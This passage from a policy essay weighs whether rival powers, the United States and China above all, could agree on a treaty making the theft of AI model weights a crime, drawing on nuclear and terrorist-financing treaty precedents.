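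China is meanwhile building its own institution, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization. In July 2026, Brunei, Iran, Sudan, Togo and Vietnam signed the agreement to establish it, according to Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026). Criminal law does not appear to be the organization's purpose, but its existence makes it less likely that Washington and Beijing will both trust the same forum.

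### Would shared fear of terrorists be enough?

Hendrycks and colleagues expect rival powers to cooperate on AI because they all fear terrorists, and the Nuclear Terrorism Convention is a precedent for such cooperation.

Shared fear of terrorism can lead governments to negotiate, but it doesn't guarantee a treaty, or a quick one. Governments feared nuclear terrorism throughout the seven years they took to negotiate a treaty on it. Russia's 2016 proposal for a treaty on chemical and biological terrorism appealed to the same kind of fear and failed.

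The theft of weights also involves a commercial motive that was largely absent from nuclear theft in 2005. A stolen frontier model could save a competing company years of work, whereas no government expected its companies to profit from plutonium stolen from a rival. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the cyber theft of trade secrets to help its own companies. By late 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise, which China denied.

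Distillation has made the quarrel worse. American agencies have publicly named Chinese companies that they accuse of extracting capabilities from American models, and China has warned of countermeasures over the American response. *China’s Position Paper on Global Cyber Governance In the Digital Intelligent Age* (2026), published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs in July, complains that supply chains are being deliberately cut. Chinese negotiators could easily see a treaty against the theft of weights as one more measure to protect an American lead.

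A theft offence doesn't apply to a developer that publishes its own model, so open-weight models needn't prevent an agreement in principle. They would still be difficult to keep out of the negotiations. American officials who fear terrorists more than competitors would want limits on publishing the most dangerous models, and the leading open-weight developers are Chinese. China could object that the offence mostly protects American secrets while the limits would mostly restrict Chinese companies. China has some secrets to protect, since Alibaba has kept the weights of several of its largest models private, but at present the bargain seems to favour the United States.

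The fear argument works better for an offence of knowingly supplying a model to someone who is building a biological or chemical weapon. No company's business depends on such customers, and every government can imagine being the target. This offence would still face the obstacles that stopped Russia's 2016 proposal, especially the belief that existing rules are enough.

An attack could change these calculations quickly. Only four states had ratified the terrorist financing convention before 11 September 2001. Seventeen days after the attacks, the Security Council ordered every state to criminalize terrorist financing, and the convention took effect the following April. Governments could move that fast partly because diplomats had finished the text in 1999.
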